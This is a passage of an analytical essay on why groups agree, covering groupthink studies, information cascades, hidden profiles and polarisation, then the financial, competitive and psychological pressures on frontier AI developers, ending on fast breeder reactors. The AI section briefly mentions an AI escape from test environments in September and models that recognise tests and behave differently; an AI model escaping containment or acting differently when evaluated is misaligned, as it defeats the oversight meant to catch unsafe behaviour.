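Janis built the chain from a handful of American decisions. Four had gone badly: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two that had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up and drew two more causes from it. A theory built from these cases will fit them, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory.

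Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, carried out the most ambitious historical test. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports that they examined Janis's seven cases and three others in which he had suspected groupthink. For each case, they sorted a set of statements about group behaviour by how well each matched historians' accounts, then compared the result with an ideal pattern of groupthink and several patterns of careful decision-making.

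Janis's labels held up for all seven of his own cases, and Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany also looked like groupthink. The American missions to recover the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and to free the hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. The Iran mission failed badly, so a group can avoid groupthink and still make a decision that ends in disaster.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of the links. Structural faults strongly predicted striving for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which in turn predicted careless decisions. Cohesion and stress added little to these predictions. Ten decisions are very few for estimating a whole chain of links. An earlier reanalysis by Clark McCauley helps explain the result for cohesion, though. All eight decisions he examined came from cohesive groups under outside threat, including the two he didn't class as groupthink,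 so neither cohesion nor threat can explain why some of the decisions were good and others bad.

Cohesion could still be necessary for groupthink, as Janis claimed. A case of groupthink in a group without cohesion would refute that, and Bertram Raven thought he had found one in the men around Nixon during Watergate. He reported that they did not like one another much, although loyalty to Nixon held them together. Janis replied that the relevant group was five members who did get along, not the twelve Raven had counted. Janis's claim is hard to refute if he can change who counts as part of the group after seeing the evidence.

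The last link, from careless procedure to bad results, has some support. Janis and two colleagues scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 and found that decisions with more procedural faults turned out worse for the United States. But as Aldag and Fuller point out, people who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the group made it badly, and anyone studying a well-known case such as Vietnam already knows the outcome.

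Esser and Lindoerfer's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986, had a similar problem. They coded 88 statements in the official report and found twice as many pointing towards groupthink as against it. They acknowledged that they had no comparison group, so any theory of poor decisions might have fitted just as well. The share of statements pointing towards groupthink also rose during the last day before launch, but any group converges as it nears a decision.

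Historians have since learned more about some of the original cases. Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson had both taken more outside advice than Janis believed, and had relied more on their own judgement than on a consensus among their advisers.

### The laboratory studies

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because the researcher sets the conditions before the group decides. Esser reviews eleven such experiments. In one of the first, published by Flowers in 1977, students played school administrators dealing with an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Groups whose leader pressed for a particular solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. It made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers.

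Later experiments on directive leaders mostly had consistent results. Leana found in 1985 that groups tended to go along with a leader who announced a preference early, even though their members privately agreed with the solution less than members of other groups did. Aldag and Fuller consider this kind of finding true almost by definition, since a leader who prevents open discussion will get less of it.

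Directive leadership has been linked to how groups discuss a problem, but it remains uncertain whether it causes worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis say that the experiments on leadership style found no harm to performance, citing Flowers among others. But Esser notes that Flowers never measured the quality of the decisions.

Cohesion alone has been a poor predictor of groupthink. Leana found more self-censorship in less cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted, and suggested that people who have worked together for a while feel secure enough to challenge one another. In Moorhead and Montanari's management simulation with student teams, cohesive teams discouraged dissent more, but their members censored themselves less and considered more options. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality.

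The evidence that cohesion leads to poor decisions is a little stronger when cohesion is combined with stress. In 1992 Marlene Turner and colleagues threatened some groups by telling them that they would be videotaped, and that recordings of poor performances would be shown to training classes. Groups that were both cohesive and threatened made poor decisions, and threatened groups did better when they had an excuse for failing. But groups that were neither cohesive nor threatened also made poor decisions, which Janis's theory doesn't explain.

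The other links have had even less testing. The only experiment on insulation found that isolated teams considered fewer options and made worse decisions, but also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often. Three of the four studies of decision procedures found some evidence that poor procedures do harm.

Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the whole model, and none whose results all agreed with it. The experiments used students working on hypothetical or simulated problems. They also thought the focus on fiascos was self-defeating, because a researcher who studies only fiascos can't find out what causes them.

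### What Janis's defenders reply

Esser thinks it is too early to accept or reject the theory. The experiments tried to create cohesion by telling a few students that their personalities matched, which may never have produced the kind of cohesion Janis had in mind, such as that of Kennedy's inner circle. Turner and colleagues argue that members must at least see themselves as a group, and that groupthink comes from trying to protect a shared positive image.

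Measurement is also a problem. When researchers used a commercial questionnaire to score each symptom separately, the scores' reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would be perfect. With a measure this unreliable, a study could easily miss a real effect. Esser also treats groupthink as a syndrome that doesn't require every symptom. For example, a group with no opponents has nobody to stereotype.

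That last reply makes the theory harder to refute but less informative. Most groups that reach a decision feel some pressure to agree and believe they are right, so Aldag and Fuller ask what is distinctive about groupthink if a few symptoms are enough. Janis himself insisted in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present, along with the causes and the careless procedure. Poor experiments can't refute his theory, as its defenders say, but they can't support it either. Decent evidence exists only for a fairly modest part of it: a leader who pushes an answer gets less discussion, and poor procedures probably lead to worse decisions.

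### Information cascades

People can also agree on something false without caring about harmony. Suppose 25 engineers judge, one after another, whether a new battery design will work. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. They can see their colleagues' earlier verdicts but not their colleagues' test results, and they start out thinking success and failure are equally likely. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

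1. The first engineer goes by the test and is right with probability 2/3.
2. If the second engineer's test agrees with that verdict, the second engineer repeats it. If not, the evidence is balanced and a coin decides.
3. Both are therefore right with probability $\frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{5}{9}$ and both wrong with probability $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\right)=\frac{2}{9}$. They disagree in the remaining 2/9 of cases.
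4. If they agree, their two verdicts outweigh any single test, so the third engineer should join them whatever the third test shows. Everyone after that is in the same position, and no later test has any effect. This is an information cascade.
5. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two engineers start afresh.

The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is

$$\frac{2/9}{2/9+5/9}=\frac{2}{7}\approx 29\%.$$

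One engineer alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the other 24 have hardly helped. If all 25 had instead written down their own test results and taken a majority vote, the chance of error would have been

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{25}{k}\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{25-k}\approx 4.2\%.$$

Adding more engineers to the line wouldn't help either. An outsider who finds a thousand of them in agreement should be only about 71% confident that they are right.

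Every engineer in this example behaves sensibly. Collins makes the same point about ordinary meetings in *Group deliberation*, where a knowledgeable colleague's support for a project is real evidence but can lead the group astray if she is wrong. In the 1990s Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory among people who were paid for correct guesses and so had no reason to please anyone. In later experiments with longer lines of people, many cascades broke because participants trusted their own information more than the model assumes.

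A cascade is fragile even in the model. After the first two verdicts, the odds in favour of the design are only 5 to 2, because the second verdict may have come from a coin toss. If somebody publishes one contrary test, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and the next engineer whose own test is also contrary will vote against the design.

### Hidden profiles

In a cascade, people can't see one another's evidence, but groups can also miss important evidence when their members are free to share it. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did. Psychologists call this way of dividing information a hidden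 profile.

For example, a group of four might be choosing between option A, which has eight advantages, and option B, which has four, all equally important. Each member knows all four of B's advantages but only two of A's, which no other member knows. Each member therefore sincerely prefers B.

Discussion might not correct this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know comes up with probability $1-0.7^4$, or about 76%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average the group will hear about three facts for B and 2.4 for A, so it will probably choose B, and everyone will think the discussion confirmed that choice.

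Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis pooled 65 hidden-profile studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. This evidence is much stronger than any for Janis's full causal chain. But it doesn't show how often companies face the problem, because the experimenters deliberately distributed the facts to mislead the groups. In a real organisation, the facts that only one person knows may support the popular option just as often.

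### Group polarisation

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students' mild approval of Charles de Gaulle and mild dislike of Americans both grew stronger after group discussion. One explanation is that members hear new arguments, mostly for the side they already favour. Another is that they compare themselves with the rest of the group and don't want to seem less committed.

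Becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake. Suppose five people start out undecided, and each then finds evidence that makes them 70% confident in a plan, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are $(7/3)^5$, or about 69 to 1, and all five people should leave the meeting almost 99% confident. If they have all read the same report, they should still be 70% confident. An observer who sees only that the group became more confident can't tell whether the rise is justified without knowing where each person's evidence came from.

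Glen Whyte used polarisation to help explain the kind of fiascos that Janis had studied. People who see a choice as one between losses tend to gamble, and discussing it with others who see it the same way can make them bolder.

### The Abilene paradox

In 1974 the management scholar Jerry Harvey described a family trip on a very hot afternoon in Texas. His father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner, and everyone agreed. The car had no air conditioning and the food was bad. Back home, they learned that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored. Harvey called this the Abilene paradox.

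A family outing isn't much evidence, but James Westphal and Michael Bednar found the same mistake when they surveyed the boards of American companies. Outside directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about the company's strategy. Directors who made this mistake were less likely to speak up, and poorly performing companies whose boards made it were more likely to keep their existing strategy.

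The Abilene paradox is close to groupthink, since people may stay silent to avoid upsetting others. But Janis mostly had in mind members who come to believe in the plan, whereas in the paradox hardly anyone does. His own cases may have included both kinds of agreement. McCauley found signs that members privately disagreed but went along in public over the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, but not in the other cases. Some of that silence may have been political, because advisers may keep quiet simply to keep their jobs.

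### CERN and the black holes

Each of these mechanisms can explain why people agree, but none shows that those people are wrong. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a hard case for anyone who wants to infer error from an explanation of agreement. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider, some critics feared that the machine would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asks how a court could judge that fear when every potential expert witness has a personal stake in the answer.

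There were certainly grounds to suspect groupthink at CERN. Johnson reports that the laboratory had very little work left besides the collider. By CERN's own account, half the world's particle physicists went there for their research, so independent experts were scarce. CERN also had legal immunity in its host countries, and no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked there.

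CERN had also kept its conclusion while changing its argument. A 2003 report relied on Stephen Hawking's theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once, which nobody has observed. When critics objected to this, CERN offered an argument that didn't depend on evaporation. Particles from space with more energy than the collider can produce have been striking stars and planets for billions of years. Critics answered that a black hole made this way would fly through the Earth, while one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that white dwarfs, which are extremely dense stars, would stop even the fast ones. If such black holes grew quickly enough to be dangerous, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

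The conclusion has stood so far. The collider has run at high energies since 2010, and searches have found no microscopic black holes. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction, and some of the feared black holes would grow slowly and might not have destroyed it yet. The white dwarfs are better evidence, because astronomers with no connection to CERN can check their existence and ages.

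The critics' suspicion of the process was still relevant. In 2010 Toby Ord and two colleagues used the collider to show how the chance of a flawed argument affects an estimate of risk. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the safety argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if this one does. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Evidence of bias is a reason to raise $P(\neg A)$, the probability that the argument is flawed, and a good independent check can lower it again.

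### Telling the mechanisms apart

An organisation could learn a lot by asking its staff anonymously, before and after an important meeting, how likely they think the plan is to work, what evidence they have, and how they think their colleagues would answer.

| Explanation | Private views before the meeting | Private views after it | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Some members have doubts | Doubts fade | More objections when the leader stays away |
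| Information cascade | Most repeat earlier verdicts | Little change | People cite one another; one public contrary result changes many minds |
| Hidden profile | Most sincerely prefer the same option | Little change | Different members know different facts, and the full list favours another option |
| Polarisation | Most lean mildly one way | Most lean strongly the same way | Confidence rises even when the arguments share one source |
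| Abilene paradox | Most have doubts | Most still have doubts | Each member thinks the others are convinced |
| Good evidence | People who worked separately agree | Little change | Their reasons differ and survive checking |

Several of these could be true at once, and the survey will fail if staff don't believe it is anonymous. But even a rough answer is useful, because each mechanism needs a different remedy. For example, a secret ballot can quickly end an Abilene paradox, but in a hidden profile it would only confirm the wrong choice, because every member would be voting sincerely.

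## What keeps AI laboratories on one course?

An outsider can't easily run a survey like that inside a frontier AI developer, but researchers have interviewed people who work at several. They found a good deal of agreement inside the companies and much less outside them. Groupthink or a cascade could explain that, but so could more ordinary pressures, such as hiring, loyalty to past decisions, money and competition.

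### What the interviews found

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report what 25 researchers told them in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. Twenty of the 25 thought that automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

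Most participants at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements, while those at universities more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants also said their colleagues mostly agreed with them.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and a former employee described watching the old objections fail one after another. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that the companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate.

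Staff at these companies evidently talk about danger. But they could spend every day for years discussing what happens if their approach succeeds and never ask whether it's the right one.

The study is small, and its sample isn't random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. One researcher developed all the categories, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts, although Anthropic was one of the companies under discussion. With seven people on one side and nine on the other, the divide could be partly due to chance. It could also be wider than it looks, because the researchers recruited some of the academics through their papers on self-improving AI, and those academics probably take the idea more seriously than most.

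Around two years earlier, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research non-profit, and found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Seven experts thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a scaled-up language model, but four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan pointed out that many people had once expected general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because that was the exciting breakthrough at the time.

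Two of the seven said researchers should concentrate on language models, regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because those are the systems available to study. That is a sensible way to choose a research project, but it means a field can put most of its effort into an approach without most of its members believing in it.

Some of the experts listed insularity and too little independent thought among the field's mistakes. McLean's sample is limited because everyone in it at least partly accepted that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody came from MIRI, an influential early safety organisation that many participants criticised. The interviews also ended in February 2024, before the first reasoning models.

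*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community sustains itself. It argues that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might meet the ideas in a reading group, take a job building language models, and then rely on the same community's forums to learn how to make those models safer. The student could get training, work and an audience without leaving the community.

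Much the same could be true of many young fields. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately don't examine parallel communities, so their description can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, cancer research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the more balanced claim that the field escaped some of academia's problems by building its own institutions, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

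### Who joins and who leaves

Several people told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies. Selection of this kind can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of AI researchers believe in a company's approach, and believers are five times as likely as doubters to join it. The share of believers among new staff is then

$$\frac{0.3\times 5}{0.3\times 5+0.7}\approx 68\%.$$

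If 5% of believers and 20% of doubters leave each year, believers will make up 78% of those who remain after three years. These invented numbers show how a minority view outside a company can become a large majority view inside it, even if everyone there speaks freely.

The former employee suggested instead that people inside the companies may be more confident because they have seen more evidence. Interviewing people once can't distinguish this explanation from selection. A better test would be to ask researchers for their views before they join and again a year later. If selection is the main cause, new recruits will already be confident on their first day. The four former employees in the study had mixed views, but they are too few to show whether people with doubts tend to leave or people develop doubts after leaving.

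Departures can also create a new company. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely. OpenAI lost some of its internal critics to a competitor that also builds large language models and takes much the same technical approach.

Safety research also suffers because many of the people best qualified to assess a frontier developer work for one. People in the field sometimes guess, without a count to go on, that more than half of its talent is at these companies. There are good reasons to work there, including access to the strongest models. But a safety researcher who concludes that the whole approach is mistaken may have to leave behind that access and their colleagues to act on the conclusion.

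### Escalation of commitment

People who stay may find it hard to abandon a decision they made themselves. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this by having 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, describe the procedure:

1. The student gives $10 million in research funds to one of two divisions. In some versions, a predecessor has already made this choice.
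2. The student sees results for the next five years, in which the chosen division has either recovered or continued to decline.
3. The student divides another $20 million between the two divisions.

Students were most likely to keep backing the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. If executives behave the same way, the person who chose a technical approach is a poor judge of evidence against it.

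Later attempts to repeat the experiment have produced weaker evidence for the effect. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. The related sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because of what they have already spent, has firmer support, though its size depends on the kind of decision.

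Researchers have proposed many other causes. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared them using a meta-analysis, complaining that hardly anyone had done so systematically in more than 35 years. One proposed cause is the feeling that a project is nearly finished, which is relevant to frontier AI because many staff think the goal is only a few years away. They may be right, but people would also need to believe something like that to keep a failing project going.

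*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), a study of commercial lending, suggests that closer monitoring can reduce escalation of commitment, as can handing a loan to a different decision maker. But some lenders avoided this scrutiny by refusing to downgrade risky borrowers, and then increased their commitment to them. Anthropic's old safety policy gave the company a similar reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

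Frontier developers don't fit the pattern of escalation very well on capability. When GPT-4.5 disappointed, OpenAI relied more on reasoning models instead of attempting an even larger pretraining run. The approach as a whole has also kept producing better models, so there has been no clear failure for the companies to ignore. The pattern fits better on containment, where OpenAI at first only repaired its test environments, though it made larger changes after the September escape.

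Developers who hand more decisions to AI systems can't assume those systems will be free of this bias. Barkett and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. When the model decided alone, it gave an average of only $4.65 million of the $20 million to a failing division it had previously chosen. But when two agents discussed the decision as equals, they escalated 99.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. The experiment used one small model from 2025, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer systems.

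### Money

Contracts, as well as psychology, can keep a company on one course. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $900.9 billion to computing and infrastructure. At the end of October 2026 its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, so the commitments equal roughly 11 years of revenue at that rate. Most of this is future spending that the company is contractually bound to make, so its executives can't disregard it the way economists advise people to disregard sunk costs.

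Anthropic depends on rapid growth to pay these bills. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, despite a 47% rise in revenue from the quarter before. Amazon and Google, which is also a competitor, supply much of the company's computing power. They also own nearly 11% and 10% of it, respectively, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

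These commitments make it expensive for Anthropic to act on some conclusions, such as that AI needs far less computing power than expected, or that developers should slow down for several years. They don't tie Anthropic to language models in particular, since the systems that Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton propose would also need a great deal of computing power.

Staff have their own money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the seven founders' combined stake was worth about $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. The founders include Jared Kaplan, who published his views on pacing two weeks after trading began, and Chris Olah, who leads research on the inner workings of the company's models.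 Forbes estimates that each is worth about $20 billion, so each would lose up to $2 billion if the share price fell 10%.

That doesn't show that either of them slants his conclusions. Kaplan argued for several restrictions that could lower the share price. Shares give staff a reason to prevent accidents, because a bad one could ruin the company, but a much weaker reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people. The listing may make some staff more independent, since someone who has sold their shares has less to lose by resigning. WGCU reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth over $1.9 billion.

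Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's listing "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The cash could help Anthropic survive a pause. But it came from investors who expect growth, and Anthropic had told them in its prospectus that AI might advance faster than anyone could oversee it. Amodei's claim will be easier to judge once a safety decision has visibly cost those shareholders money.

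### Competition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). By 2026, employees of several companies were saying that this race had begun. Axios reported that the signatories of that year's petition to slow development wrote that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

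A simple model shows how this could happen even if every company wants to slow down. Suppose there are $n$ companies. Each gains $b$ by continuing at full speed instead of slowing down, and each company that continues adds an expected harm $h$ to every company, including itself. If $k$ of the others continue, a company's payoffs are

$$\text{continue: } b-(k+1)h,\qquad \text{slow down: } -kh.$$

Continuing is better by $b-h$, whatever the others do. But if everyone continues, each company gets $b-nh$, while if everyone slows down, each gets 0. Every company therefore prefers a joint slowdown, yet continues anyway, whenever

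$$h<b<nh.$$

With five companies, a gain of 10 and a harm of 3, the payoffs to any one company are:

| | Other four slow down | Other four continue |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 0 | −12 |
| It continues | 7 | −5 |

Each company does 7 better by continuing, so all five continue and end up with −5 instead of 0. The range of values that produces this result grows with $n$, so every new developer makes the problem worse, including one founded out of concern for safety. The model also includes only harm to the companies. The public bears much of the risk, so society could need a slowdown even when the companies wouldn't want one.

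The situation is more hopeful if the gain from continuing is still 10 when the others continue, but only 2 when they slow down, because nobody is then about to overtake. Continuing while the others slow down would yield 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 from slowing down too. Each company would therefore keep to a joint slowdown as long as it trusted the others to do the same, so a reliable way for companies to check on one another could be enough to sustain an agreement. With the original payoffs, an agreement would need penalties, because each company would break it even if it trusted everyone.

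*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the more hopeful version. Two players raced each other, and unsafe moves brought higher immediate payoffs and faster progress but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices, which suggests that the temptation is weaker when nobody is ahead. But companies may be less careful than these players, who bore the risk of their own unsafe moves, because companies can pass much of their risk on to other people.

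The companies' claim that they can't slow down alone is also convenient for them, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. OpenAI's record suggests that the claim is slightly exaggerated. The company interrupted important training twice in 2026, and The Paypers reports that in October it was telling investors that its growth had accelerated since the launch of Astra. A company can evidently withstand a pause of a few weeks, though this is little evidence that it could withstand a pause of a year.

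*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that companies cooperate on safety research. This is less demanding than a slowdown because it reduces $h$ without requiring anyone to give up $b$. But a smaller $h$ also makes continuing more attractive, so cooperation helps only if the research reduces the danger by more than the extra speed adds to it.

### Two kinds of feedback

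Competition corrects some mistakes quickly. A company with a wrong idea about how to make models good at programming will lose customers within months to one with a better idea. But rivals can only expose a mistake that they don't share. If every large developer relies on language models, competition can show which of them builds the best language models, but not whether a different approach would have worked better.

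A wrong idea about safety can last much longer than one about capability. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that capability research has to show what a system can do, while safety research has to show what it won't do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. One good proof shows that a model can prove a theorem, but one harmless conversation is very little evidence that a model is safe.

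The difference is easy to put into numbers. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests, it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a developer needs

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n\ge\frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both, which models that recognise tests may not do. A developer could therefore be wrong about a model's safety and still see encouraging results until an accident happens, much as OpenAI and Anthropic mistakenly believed that their test environments were closed.

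Independent checks could shorten that delay, but they seem to be rare. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red team for its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and one person judged every paper. The true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

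*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers far more papers but addresses a different question. Of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, 0.8% used evidence from systems in actual use, and 0.4% audited such a system. The count leaves out what companies learn privately from monitoring their own products. That information may be the best early warning available, and the people who have it face pressures from hiring, money and competition.

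### The case for persistence

These pressures could also keep a company on a course that happens to be right. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades, and the people who stayed with them looked stubborn for much of that time, as did those who later bet on making language models larger. Transformer notes that a university could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, because training a language model then took only a handful of graphics chips. OpenAI made it instead, in 2018. Money alone doesn't explain that, and a willingness to persist with an unfashionable idea may be part of the reason.

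This history is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 100 groups each persist with an unpopular idea, and five turn out to be right. People will write books about the five, and their readers could easily conclude that persistence works. The history does count against critics who keep repeating objections that have already failed, but it doesn't show that today's developers are right.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a more general defence, the "Hiding Hand", quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019). He argued that planners take on a project because they underestimate its difficulties, get stuck with it, and then sometimes solve problems that would have scared them off at the start. If Hirschman is right, a fully realistic founder might never begin anything ambitious. He based the idea on eleven projects and accepted that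 it had limits.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, thinks Hirschman's idea is wrong. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, he objects that Hirschman had too few cases and chose them by how they had turned out. With the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he examined a much larger sample and found that Hirschman's pattern was rare. More often, planners who underestimated the costs had also overestimated the benefits. ENR's *Study* describes later research from Oxford on 2,062 public projects, which found that planners overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%. At that rate, a project that promises $1.40 for every dollar spent would return between 47 and 93 cents.

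Flyvbjerg's data are convincing for railways and dams, where one success can't be worth a hundred times its cost. In research, one success can make up for many failures. If an investor puts $1 billion into each of 20 ideas, loses everything on 19 and gets $40 billion from the last, the typical project was a total loss but the investor has doubled their money. Flyvbjerg's evidence that rescues are rare therefore doesn't settle whether someone should have backed neural networks.

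The reverse is true for safety, where one failure can outweigh 19 successes. Hirschman's argument also depends on planners discovering that they are in trouble while they can still act. An engineer building a dam sees the water coming through, but a developer whose safety methods have a hidden flaw may see nothing wrong, and so have no reason to look for the creative solution Hirschman was counting on.

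## Which large technical programmes revisited their founding assumptions, and which did not?

Most of the projects in Flyvbjerg's data, such as railways and dams, used technology that engineers already understood. Five programmes that depended on unproven technology are closer to frontier AI, and official reports and histories describe in some detail what people believed, who objected and what happened. The fast breeder reactor, Space Shuttle and Japanese Fifth Generation computer programmes all kept a founding assumption long after there was good evidence against it. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and NASA's Moon programme each gave one up in time.

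### Fast breeder reactors

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the main fuel of ordinary nuclear power stations. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. A breeder reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which can sustain one, and makes more plutonium than it burns. In principle, it could get about a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium as an ordinary reactor does.

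Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, trace six countries' attempts to make this a commercial technology. They wrote for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms control experts, and list four assumptions behind the programmes:

1. Uranium is scarce, and large-scale nuclear power would soon use up the best deposits.
2. Breeders would quickly compete on cost with ordinary, water-cooled reactors.
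3. Breeders could be as safe and reliable as water-cooled reactors.
4. Governments could manage the risk that plutonium fuel would help more countries build nuclear weapons.

They conclude that all four were wrong. They aren't neutral, since Thomas Cochran published a book criticising the American programme in 1974, and he and Frank von Hippel signed a minority report against it in 1977. Another contributor, Gennadi Pshakin, doesn't share the report's pessimism about the future of breeders. But much of the evidence compares official forecasts with what happened later, which anyone can check.

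The first assumption was reasonable when scientists made it. In the 1940s the known uranium ore seemed barely enough for a modest number of weapons, and Walter Zinn, who directed the early American work, saw no hope for nuclear power without breeding. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told President Kennedy that breeders were essential to its large-scale use in the long run. In 1971 President Nixon promised a successful breeder demonstration by 1980.

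Evidence against the third assumption came early. A fast breeder needs fast neutrons, and water slows them down, so engineers cooled it with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. In 1956 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme and had tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a submarine, called such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate, susceptible to prolonged shutdown". He chose water for the navy, but the civilian programme kept developing breeders. Its first breeder had partially melted down in 1955, and a larger breeder near Detroit did the same in 1966. After four years of repairs, the Detroit reactor produced 3.4% of its possible output in 1971.

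The case for breeders also depended on a forecast of demand. In 1974 the AEC projected that the United States would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2008, enough to supply four times as much electricity as the country used that year. It believed American uranium could sustain less than 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors, so breeders looked indispensable. Actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. Uranium also turned out to be much more abundant than expected, but with so few reactors, a shortage would have been far off anyway.

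The cost assumption is easy to test with the figures that Cochran and colleagues give. If a breeder costs $\Delta K$ more to build per kilowatt of capacity, owners pay a share $r$ of that each year, and the reactor runs for a fraction $f$ of the 8,760 hours in a year, then each kilowatt-hour costs an extra

$$\frac{r\,\Delta K}{8760\,f}.$$

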